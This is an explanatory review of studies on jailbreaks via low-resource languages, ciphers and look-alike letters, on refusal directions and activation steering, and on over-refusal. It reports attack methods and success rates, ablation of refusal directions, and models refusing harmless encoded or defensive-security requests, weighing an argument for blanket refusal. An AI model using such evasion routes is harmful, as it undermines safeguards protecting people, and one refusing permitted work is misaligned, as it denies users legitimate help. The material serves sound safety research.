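To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations h(x) at the last token of each prompt x in one layer. They average the two sets and take the difference:

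v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Each μ is the average for one set, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of any prompt is then

s(x) = h(x) · v

which measures how far the prompt lies along the direction. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (4, 1) scores 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2, which falls between the harmless average of −0.4 and the harmful average of 4.6.

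If the scores separate the two sets, the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers can remove the part of the activations that lies along v and see whether the model stops refusing, or add more of v and see whether it starts.

### Harmful prompts that score too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, applied this method to three small open models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

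| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages alone. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the models depend on this direction when they refuse.

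The same direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, even though it was computed without data from them. Aziz and colleagues measured the separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 for the rest. Yoruba prompts remained separable in this study, whereas *Minionese* found its probes close to chance in late layers. The results may differ because Aziz and colleagues read a middle layer.

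Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In an invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.

| Language | Scores of four harmless prompts | Scores of four harmful prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Low-resource language | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 of 4 |

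In both languages, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. AUC depends only on that order, so it is perfect in both. But three of the four harmful prompts in the low-resource language score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch all four without refusing any harmless prompts in that language. In English, the same threshold would refuse two harmless prompts, so each language needs its own threshold.

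Real models may not apply a threshold this sharply, but an intervention by Aziz and colleagues supports the general idea. They restored refusals in low-resource languages by adding the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, and they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

A simpler possible cause of a lower average is that the model fully recognises some harmful prompts and completely misses the others. If it recognised 70% of them and did no better than chance on the remaining 30%, the AUC would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. But Qwen failed to refuse 71% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages. In a language with an AUC of 0.85, the unrecognised 30% would explain less than half of a failure rate that high.

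### What the score might be picking up

The harmful prompts in this study came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. The direction may therefore partly track words that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that classifiers trained on activations did clearly better than keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

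This matters more in languages that a model reads badly, since a few familiar words could raise the score of a request it mostly does not understand. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages, the three models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would score about 25%. The test's set-up may have lowered these scores. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 43% and 44% for two of the same models on a similar test in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Still, a model that registers danger in an Amharic request may not understand it well enough to give a harmful answer.

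Aziz and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the other replies gave useful help. Their results therefore explain why refusals disappear, but some of the replies that replaced them may be irrelevant rather than successful jailbreaks.

### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

If harmful prompts are separable from harmless ones but score too low, a developer should be able to restore refusals without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a small classifier. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and combined these into ten summary directions, so each prompt received ten scores instead of one. They trained the classifier on these scores, using prompts in high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.

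The method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the classifier labels a prompt harmless. Removing it should also reduce over-refusal. The method does not change the model's weights.

The researchers judged the repair by its selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The harm gap is calculated the same way, but with harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. The researchers compared the repair with two existing methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, using the same training prompts for all three. The results are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages.

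| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by about the same amount, so it made the models no more selective. With AdaSteer, the models refused more than half of all harmless prompts. They also refused more harmful prompts than they did with CAST, so AdaSteer would have looked better if judged on that measure alone.

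The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Training a classifier only on high-resource languages improved selectivity for Qwen and Gemma but lowered it for Llama, from 26.6 to 19.0. Adding the 32 target-language examples of each kind raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5. Evidently, a new language shifts scores by different amounts in different models.

Even with the repair, the models failed to refuse a third of harmful prompts, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these prompts harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly, but the model did not refuse even after the method added the direction. In Amharic, an extreme case, the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still refused only about a third. A low harmfulness score therefore cannot fully explain Qwen's failures. The model may also have trouble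 turning the signal into a refusal in a language it writes poorly.

### The case that harm itself is blurred

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had proposed a different explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that nearly the same direction controls refusal across the languages in which a model refuses reliably. Removing the English direction caused models to answer most harmful requests in other languages too. They concluded that these languages share a refusal mechanism, and that jailbreaks succeed because the model does not separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough outside English.

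The silhouette score measures how well a model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It compares how close each prompt lies to others in its own group with how close it lies to the other group. The score approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. Prompts that got past the model's refusals lay between the harmful and harmless clusters.

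Yoruba is a problem for this explanation. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's 0.22, yet the model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba scores well because its harmful prompts form a compact group, even though that group isn't well separated from the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor guide to how well a model recognises harm.

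A later test fits their explanation better. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

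The model failed to refuse more often in languages where the two groups were less separated, with only Tajik and Bashkir out of order. This result comes from one model and five languages, and the same lack of training data could weaken both separation and refusal without one causing the other.

Low silhouette scores are also compatible with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found. The silhouette score uses distances across all dimensions of the activations, while AUC uses position along a single direction. Suppose every harmful prompt is at 1 along that direction and every harmless prompt is at 0, but prompts in both groups differ by as much as 100 along other directions, such as one for topic. Two harmful prompts are then about as far apart as a harmful and a harmless one, so the silhouette score is close to 0 even though the AUC is 1.

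The similarity between the Bashkir and English directions also depends on the layer. At the layer Ivanova used for the main comparison, the two were almost perpendicular, but several layers later they were more alike. A model might therefore represent harm in Bashkir too late for the layers that normally start a refusal.

Both groups' interventions suggest a mixture of causes. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests that Ivanova's model failed to refuse from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. In Belarusian, which the model handles much better, the share fell from about 25% to 1%. The model can evidently refuse in all three languages, but a stronger signal does not always make it do so.

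Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) add evidence for a shared mechanism in *Safety Kernel*. For each of six languages, they ranked activations in Qwen3-8B by how strongly each responded to unsafe prompts. They kept those that ranked highly in all six languages, about 0.12% of the activations they analysed. Setting these to zero raised the average attack success rate from 16% to 69%, while setting the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero raised it to only 18%. Studies usually count only one of the six languages, Bengali, as low-resource, so the result may not extend to other low-resource languages such as Amharic.

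### Safety training at a language-neutral layer

If models represent requests in a form that is partly independent of language, safety training that acts on that form might carry over to more languages. Yang and colleagues tried to do this with LASA. They first looked for the layer where translations of the same question are closest together relative to different questions in the same language. In the seven models they examined, this layer was 44% to 68% of the way through the network. Earlier and later layers grouped prompts mainly by language.

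They trained a small classifier to detect harm from the activations at this layer, using only English, Chinese and Korean data. They then trained the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the model receives a short written instruction to refuse in the user's language.

Yang and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 2.8% across ten languages and two benchmarks. Most of that drop did not require their special layer, since the best ordinary training method reached 4.4% with the same three languages. The layer's advantage is clearer in languages missing from the safety training. On one benchmark, six ordinary methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate in English to 2% or less but left it between 44% and 57% in Swahili, where it was 56% before training. Yang and colleagues reduced the Swahili rate to 13%.

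The ordinary methods give unusually direct evidence of mismatched generalization, because the researchers chose the training languages. Qwen learned to refuse in three languages but improved little or not at all in Swahili. LASA's success suggests that the problem was not mainly an inability to recognise harm, since a classifier trained without Swahili examples could detect it from activations in the middle of the network. The choice of layer also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama's final layer instead, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, higher than with the best ordinary method.

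Recognition still depended on how well the model knew the language. Among Qwen2.5 models, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test, though the gains shrank at higher scores. The fitted curve explains 99% of the variation, but a close fit is not surprising because the curve has three adjustable constants and the study covered only six model sizes.

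The models kept their scores on general ability tests, so they were not refusing everything. But those tests contain few questions on sensitive subjects, and would be a poor measure of how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### A more precise account of the mismatch

In the original account of mismatched generalization, a model responds to unfamiliar inputs without regard to safety. The results in low-resource languages suggest that safety behaviour is often weakened rather than absent. Some ability to recognize harm carries over to these languages along with understanding, and it carries over more reliably than refusal does. A model can therefore fail to refuse a harmful request for three reasons: it may not understand the request, it may understand it without registering the harm, or it may register the harm too weakly to refuse.

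Compliance given decoding depends on both whether the model recognizes harm and whether it then refuses, and greater capability may not improve both. If harm recognition improves with understanding, as it did in the Qwen2.5 models, then a model that learns to read Swahili better should also detect harmful Swahili requests better. It would not necessarily refuse them, so the developer might still have to adjust the refusal threshold. Using 32 examples of each kind may do much of this, far fewer than it would take to teach the model about harm in each language from scratch.

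All these studies used small open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and relied largely on machine-translated prompts. The strongest commercial models may work differently, and outside researchers usually cannot read their activations.

### Much less is known about ciphers

The closest comparable test for ciphers is in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a probe to detect dangerous scientific content from Llama 3.1 8B's activations on plain text, then applied it to text in five ciphers and encodings. The model could not read them, and the probe's AUC was about 0.60, close to chance. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached 0.99 without being retrained, almost as high as on plain text.

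The harm signal in this experiment appeared once the model could decode the text, as expected if a model must understand text before it can recognise harm in it. But He and colleagues did not measure whether the model refused. The probe read the model's replies as well as the requests, so it may have detected harm in an answer the model had already begun to give. Detecting that would be useful for monitoring, but it does not show that the model recognised the request as harmful before answering.

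Frank's experiments address that question more directly. In them, the signal for sensitive requests was much weaker when the requests were in a cipher taught in the prompt. That cipher was new to the models, whereas He and colleagues had trained their models extensively on theirs, so the signal may strengthen as decoding becomes more fluent. No study has yet followed one model from poor to fluent decoding while measuring both the harm signal and refusals.

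Other disguises may interfere at a different point. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and reports that a role-play jailbreak weakened only the refusal signal, while one that hid a request in program code weakened both. In LASA's tests with emoji, attack success fell to 3% when the symbols closely matched the words of a request, but only to 11% when the model had to infer the meaning. A cipher that takes several steps to decode might cause the same difficulty, because the meaning may not yet be available at the layer where the classifier is applied.

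Evidence is lacking partly because the models whose activations researchers can examine are often too weak to read encoded text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. The open model gpt-oss-20b would be a better subject because it could read many of the ciphers in Handa and colleagues' tests. Researchers could compare its harm signal before and after the decoded request appears in its written reasoning.

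## Tests that also send harmless encoded requests

A model scored as refusing 95 of 100 encoded harmful requests may have decoded them and detected the harm. It may instead reject everything written in that encoding, or fail to decode the text and give a confused reply that the scoring counts as a refusal. A test that sends only harmful requests cannot distinguish these cases.

Researchers can tell the cases apart by sending harmless requests in the same encoding and checking whether the model can decode them. The figures in this table are invented.

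| What the model does | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap (percentage points) | Decoding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text and judges it | 95% | 10% | 85 | 100% |
| Rejects the format | 95% | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| Cannot read the text | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |

The harm gap, the difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, is informative only if the two sets cover the same subjects. Otherwise, the model might be refusing the harmful requests because of their subject rather than their harmfulness. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme, such as defamation.

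Researchers rarely test how models respond to harmless encoded requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* checked eleven papers on jailbreaks that rewrite a request and two benchmarks of over-refusal. Only one of the thirteen, by Handa and colleagues, measured how often models wrongly treated harmless text in a cipher as unsafe. They rewrote their 50 harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming words, and the error rate reached 40% for gpt-oss-20b in one cipher.

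### Four models and look-alike letters

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* ran the full comparison on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main encoding replaces 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look almost identical. For example, the word "peace" written in Cyrillic letters looks the same to a person on screen, but all five characters the computer stores differ from the Latin ones.

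The researchers sent all 100 JailbreakBench pairs in plain text and again in look-alike letters, inside a short template labelling the request as encoded. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
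| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

In plain text, Llama and Qwen distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost equally well. Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points, and Qwen refused 92% and 11%, a gap of 81. When the requests were written in look-alike letters, Llama refused 99% of both kinds, a gap of 0, while Qwen refused 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, a gap of 61. A benchmark that sent only harmful requests would rank Llama slightly above Qwen and would not show that Llama also refused almost all the harmless requests, while Qwen answered most of them.

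Such a benchmark would barely distinguish the four models. Their refusal rates on harmful requests span 57 points in plain text but only 8 points in look-alike letters, and four identical models would typically span about 4 points by chance. On harmless requests, refusal rates span 15 points in plain text and 69 points in look-alike letters.

The models could restate 88% to 98% of the requests written in look-alike letters, and they decoded harmless and harmful requests about equally well, so failure to read the text does not explain these results. Tülu was the main exception, decoding 78% of harmless requests and 88% of harmful ones, but that difference is too small to account for its refusals.

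When harmful requests were encoded, the refusal rate stayed above 90% in three models and rose from 38% to 91% in Mistral. Mismatched generalization would instead lead us to expect fewer refusals in an unfamiliar encoding. The models still refused encoded requests, but they were much less able to make an exception for harmless ones. The fall in the harm gap is statistically clear for every model except Mistral.

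These refusals include replies that only repeated the encoded text or were irrelevant, because the judge counted those as refusals too. The researchers therefore recalculated each gap without the repeated text. For look-alike letters, the gaps changed little enough to pass their check in all four models.

### The effect of announcing an encoding

Unlike the plain requests, the encoded ones had unusual letters and came inside a template. To separate the effects of the letters and the template, the researchers put plain requests in the same template. This was a separate run, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

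| Model | Harmless requests refused: plain / template only / encoded | Harm gap: plain / template only / encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% / 83% / 99% | 83 / 16 / −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% / 12% / 33% | 82 / 80 / 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% / 46% / 50% | 80 / 52 / 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% / 12% / 64% | 36 / 48 / 27 |

Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in ordinary English when a template falsely described them as encoded. The template accounts for 67 of the 84 points by which Llama's harm gap shrank. Computational overload cannot explain those 67 points, because there was nothing to decode. Llama may have learned to treat mentions of encoding as a sign of an attack, but the false description could also have made the requests look suspicious.

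Qwen showed the opposite pattern, losing about 2 points to the template and 25 to the look-alike letters. The same attack can therefore reduce two models' harm gaps for different reasons. Most cipher studies also tell the model that the text is in code, so their refusal rates may partly measure how models react to being told this.

### Other encodings gave different results

The researchers tried seven encodings. None of the four models could read Base64. The models refused nearly 100% of both harmful and harmless requests in the encodings they could not read at all.

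Besides look-alike letters, only one encoding passed the researchers' checks on more than one model. It uses the bold mathematical letters in Unicode, the standard for computer text, as in 𝐡𝐞𝐥𝐥𝐨. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could read these letters perfectly.

| Model | Bold letters: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% / 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% / 9% | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% / 6% | 38 |
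| Mistral 7B | 100% / 100% | Not defined, because it could not read the text |

These results look more like mismatched generalization. Tülu refused 95% of the harmful requests in plain text but only 44% in bold letters, although it understood them. We can't tell how many of the replies that weren't refusals gave harmful help. The researchers did not report attack success rates because their automated judge of harmful answers also flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain-text requests.

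Tülu's results also show why reports of the harm gap should include both refusal rates. Its gap was fairly similar with look-alike letters (45 points) and bold letters (38 points), but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each case. With look-alike letters, Tülu refused about half of the harmless requests, while with bold letters it failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones.

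The study's main comparison uses only look-alike letters. The choice of encodings may have exaggerated the problem, because the check for repeated text tended to exclude encodings in which models kept a larger harm gap. The researchers also set their thresholds on the same 200 requests they used for the results, so the pattern needs testing on new requests.

### Near the ceiling

Llama refused 92% of harmful requests in plain text, so encoding could raise that rate by at most 8 points, while its refusal rate for harmless requests could rise by up to 90. An encoding that makes a model more likely to refuse any request will therefore shrink the harm gap, even if the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

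With look-alike letters, harmless prompts might score too high, whereas in low-resource languages harmful prompts often scored too low to trigger a refusal. A yes-or-no measure of refusal cannot show whether the model still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones.

The researchers tried to test whether encoding damages the models' recognition of harm or only their use of it. They trained a probe on the activations from plain-text requests and applied it to the encoded versions, where it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. But these were the same requests it had been trained on in plain text, so it could identify them individually. On requests left out of its training, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. Request length alone gives an AUC of 0.65, so the lowest of these scores may not reflect any recognition of harm. The researchers withdrew their original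 result, and it remains unclear which explanation is right.

All four models are small and similar in size, so the study also cannot show whether the harm gap grows with capability. GPT-5's results on Handa and colleagues' ciphers suggest that a stronger model can still tell harmful encoded requests from harmless ones, but that test did not measure a harm gap on matched requests.

### Further training raised both gaps

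Tülu 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released a version from each stage. All the versions start from the same base model. Instruction training comes first, then preference training, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | 100% / 45% | 96% / 17% | 96% / 16% |
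| Harm gap in plain text | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | 99% / 79% | 90% / 61% | 94% / 48% |
| Harm gap in look-alike letters | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Distance between the gaps | 35 | 50 | 34 |

From the first version to the last, the harm gap rose by 25 points in plain text and 26 points in look-alike letters, so the difference between the two hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu's developers had aimed for this by adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

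Preference training widened the gap in plain text by 24 points but the gap in look-alike letters by only 9, so the difference between them grew. The final stage then added 17 points in look-alike letters and almost nothing in plain text. With only three versions of one model, it is hard to say whether this pattern reflects what the model learns at each stage.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* concludes that the training did not repair the loss caused by the encoding. That is true if the loss is measured in percentage points. But the encoded gap grew from 36% of the plain-text gap to 58%, so the final model kept a larger share of its ability to tell the requests apart when they were encoded. Either way, the training helped with encoded text, so safety training in ordinary language evidently carries over partly to some encodings.

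A benchmark with only harmful requests would have missed this improvement. It would have shown refusals falling from 99% to 94%, which is small enough to be chance and would count as a worse result.

The researchers made a related mistake before they had plain-text results. They saw the models refuse fewer harmless encoded requests from stage to stage and concluded that training was repairing the effect of the encoding. The plain-text results showed that the models were becoming less likely to refuse harmless requests in general, so the researchers withdrew the claim.

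### Refusing to decode and refusing to help

The harm gap treats refusing a harmful request as correct. But a user may ask only what an encoded text means, and decoding a dangerous question is different from answering it. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, by Maskey, Dras and Naseem, therefore treats refusing harmful instructions and avoiding harmful output as separate kinds of safety. The researchers count a refusal to decrypt a harmful question as over-refusal, because the question by itself gives no harmful help.

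They asked five models to decrypt harmless texts, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers. If a model decrypts harmful text less accurately than harmless text, it may be able to decrypt the harmful text better than it does. The table shows how often three of the models recovered the exact text, averaged over an alphabet shift, a reversed alphabet, Morse code and Bacon's cipher. The models almost never decoded Bacon's cipher, which limits the averages to about 75%.

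| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |

The remaining two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, decrypted so little that their results are almost no evidence about safety. Maskey and colleagues wanted models to decrypt harmful instructions normally but hold back on harmful answers, and none did. Claude's accuracy fell by 25 points on harmful instructions and 20 on harmful answers, while GPT-4o treated all three kinds of text much the same. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 17 and 18 points, and these drops are too similar to support Maskey and colleagues' description of it as closer to the ideal.

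Decoding errors probably explain some of these falls. With the reversed alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% on harmless texts to 58% on harmful instructions, but a score for overlapping words and phrases fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude still recovered most of the text, so it cannot have refused very often. With the alphabet shift, both measures fell by about 35 points, as they would if Claude had refused about a third of the requests. The harmless texts also differed from the harmful ones in subject and length, so these falls are not harm gaps.

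*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) suggests that correct refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones work differently inside a model. The study examined Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and decryption. Correct refusals shared one direction in the model's activations across tasks, while the directions for mistaken refusals varied from task to task. Removing the shared direction suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so a developer who wants a model to decrypt more texts can't simply make it less inclined to refuse.

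### Should a model refuse all encoded text?

Blanket refusal has practical advantages. The model doesn't have to judge text it may misread, and a user with a good reason can often decode the text with a free tool and send it again in plain English. Blanket refusal might be reasonable for encodings with few ordinary uses, such as look-alike letters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* mentions this argument but takes no position on it.

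Whether stricter refusal is worthwhile depends partly on how many encoded requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in look-alike letters and only ten are harmful. At Llama's refusal rates, it would refuse all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 9,890 harmless requests. At Qwen's rates, it would refuse about nine of the ten and about 3,000 harmless ones. Llama's rates would therefore stop roughly one more harmful request but block almost 6,900 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if the one request were dangerous enough. JailbreakBench's harmless requests also deal with sensitive themes, so models might refuse everyday requests less often.

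Base64 and common ciphers have many more legitimate uses, from programming to puzzles. Security work is the most serious example, because attackers hide malicious code in encodings and defenders have to find out what it does. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes software that prepares suspicious packages for a language model to classify. Its decoding step was active on 89% of files. Because the software does the decoding, a model that refused encoded text could still be useful for this task. But the software could not unpack one piece of hidden code that was compressed as well as Base64-encoded, and analysts may want a model's help with such cases.

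Defenders already face refusals in plain English. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12% of the prompts overall and 34% of those about analysing malware, counting vague, generic advice as refusal. The models were more likely to refuse prompts that stated the user's authorization. Campbell and colleagues did not test encoded text, but their results suggest that explaining a request won't reliably overcome a refusal based on how it looks. They also note that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an AI agent working alone may fail.

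Blanket refusal also protects only against formats that the model rejects. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests in look-alike letters but 59% in bold ones. A developer would have to extend the rule to every encoding the model can read, including codes that users invent in the prompt. A rule covering all unfamiliar text could also shut out speakers of low-resource languages. Three small models had refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in those languages. Not all safety systems react this way, since *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that two guard models blocked text for its format alone.

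Developers can teach a model to recognize when encoded text is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard-model study, pairs examples of risky encoded requests with ordinary ones, such as decoding the Base64 for "Hello World".

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to comply with limited requests to translate, encode or otherwise transform text that the user supplies, even if they would normally have to refuse to produce that content. They must not add or correct dangerous details. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and could transform it with many other tools, so the model adds little risk. The Model Spec does not list decoding as an example, but the same reasoning covers it when the encoding is public.

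Maskey and colleagues and OpenAI's policy would both allow a model to decode a harmful question without answering it. If the encoded text already contains a harmful answer, Maskey and colleagues want the model to suppress it, while OpenAI's reasoning would often allow the model to decode it. Whether the model should decode the text depends largely on whether the user could have read it without the model. Anyone can decode Base64, but a model that breaks an unknown cipher may give the user new information.

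OpenAI has also shifted the focus of some of its safety training from the request to the answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training centred on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make its output safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. This could help with encoded requests, because safety training covers harmful answers in plain English even when it doesn't cover the encoded question. It may help less when the user also asks for an encoded answer.

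## Comparisons across many models: does vulnerability rise with capability overall?

Most jailbreaks use ordinary language, which even small models can read. Getting better at decoding does not make a model more vulnerable to these jailbreaks, so they need not follow the pattern seen with ciphers. A stronger model could still be easier to jailbreak because it follows complicated instructions better, or harder because it is better at working out what the user wants.

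Latif and colleagues tried several kinds of rewording on the same models. The table gives the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model fulfilled, averaged over the variants of each kind.

| Model | Plain requests | Persuasion | Ciphers and encodings | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 45% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 48% | 1% | 7% |
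| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 83% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 88% | 2% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 59% | 97% | 1% | 33% |

On plain requests, the smallest model looks safer than all three commercial ones. With persuasive wording, it fulfilled 83% of the requests, while the commercial models fulfilled between 17% and 48%. Cipher jailbreaks rarely succeeded on any model, whether because the model refused or because it couldn't decode the request. An average over many kinds of jailbreak therefore mostly reflects the ones that every model can read, which the stronger models usually resisted better.

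### One model attacking another

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as the attackers. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that these models would not refuse the task. Each attacker then wrote persuasive or role-play prompts, read the target's replies and tried again, up to 25 times per request. The researchers tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets on 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harmless multiple-choice test.

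Stronger models were both better attackers and harder targets, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues described this with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Their median line across most of the targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.79

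The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. This line predicts that the attacker will succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scored 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against one that scored 80%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also came close to the results for commercial reasoning models.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less effective at jailbreaking models as models surpass them in capability. By the same reasoning, each stronger open model puts existing systems at greater risk, because anyone can use it to attack them.

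This account does not fit ciphers well. An attacker needs almost no skill to encode a request in Base64, because a free program can do it. The capability gap between attacker and target therefore matters much less than whether the target can decode the request.

Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training was the reason. The Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests, which may explain part of their resistance. Later Llama models returned to the trend, which suggests that capability alone did not protect the early ones.

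Results from human attackers give the trend less support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition in 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. When the organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others, more capable models failed only slightly less often, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4o, but it was not harder to attack to the same degree. The competition is not a direct test of the forecast, because many of the attacks hid instructions in material that the agent read, and resisting those is a different problem from refusing a harmful request.

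Attackers can also use more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested models on classification tasks such as spam detection. At every model size studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than developers gained from spending it on training against attacks. That training became more worthwhile as models grew, though, and if the trend continued, developers would eventually have the advantage.

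### Equal shifts that look unequal

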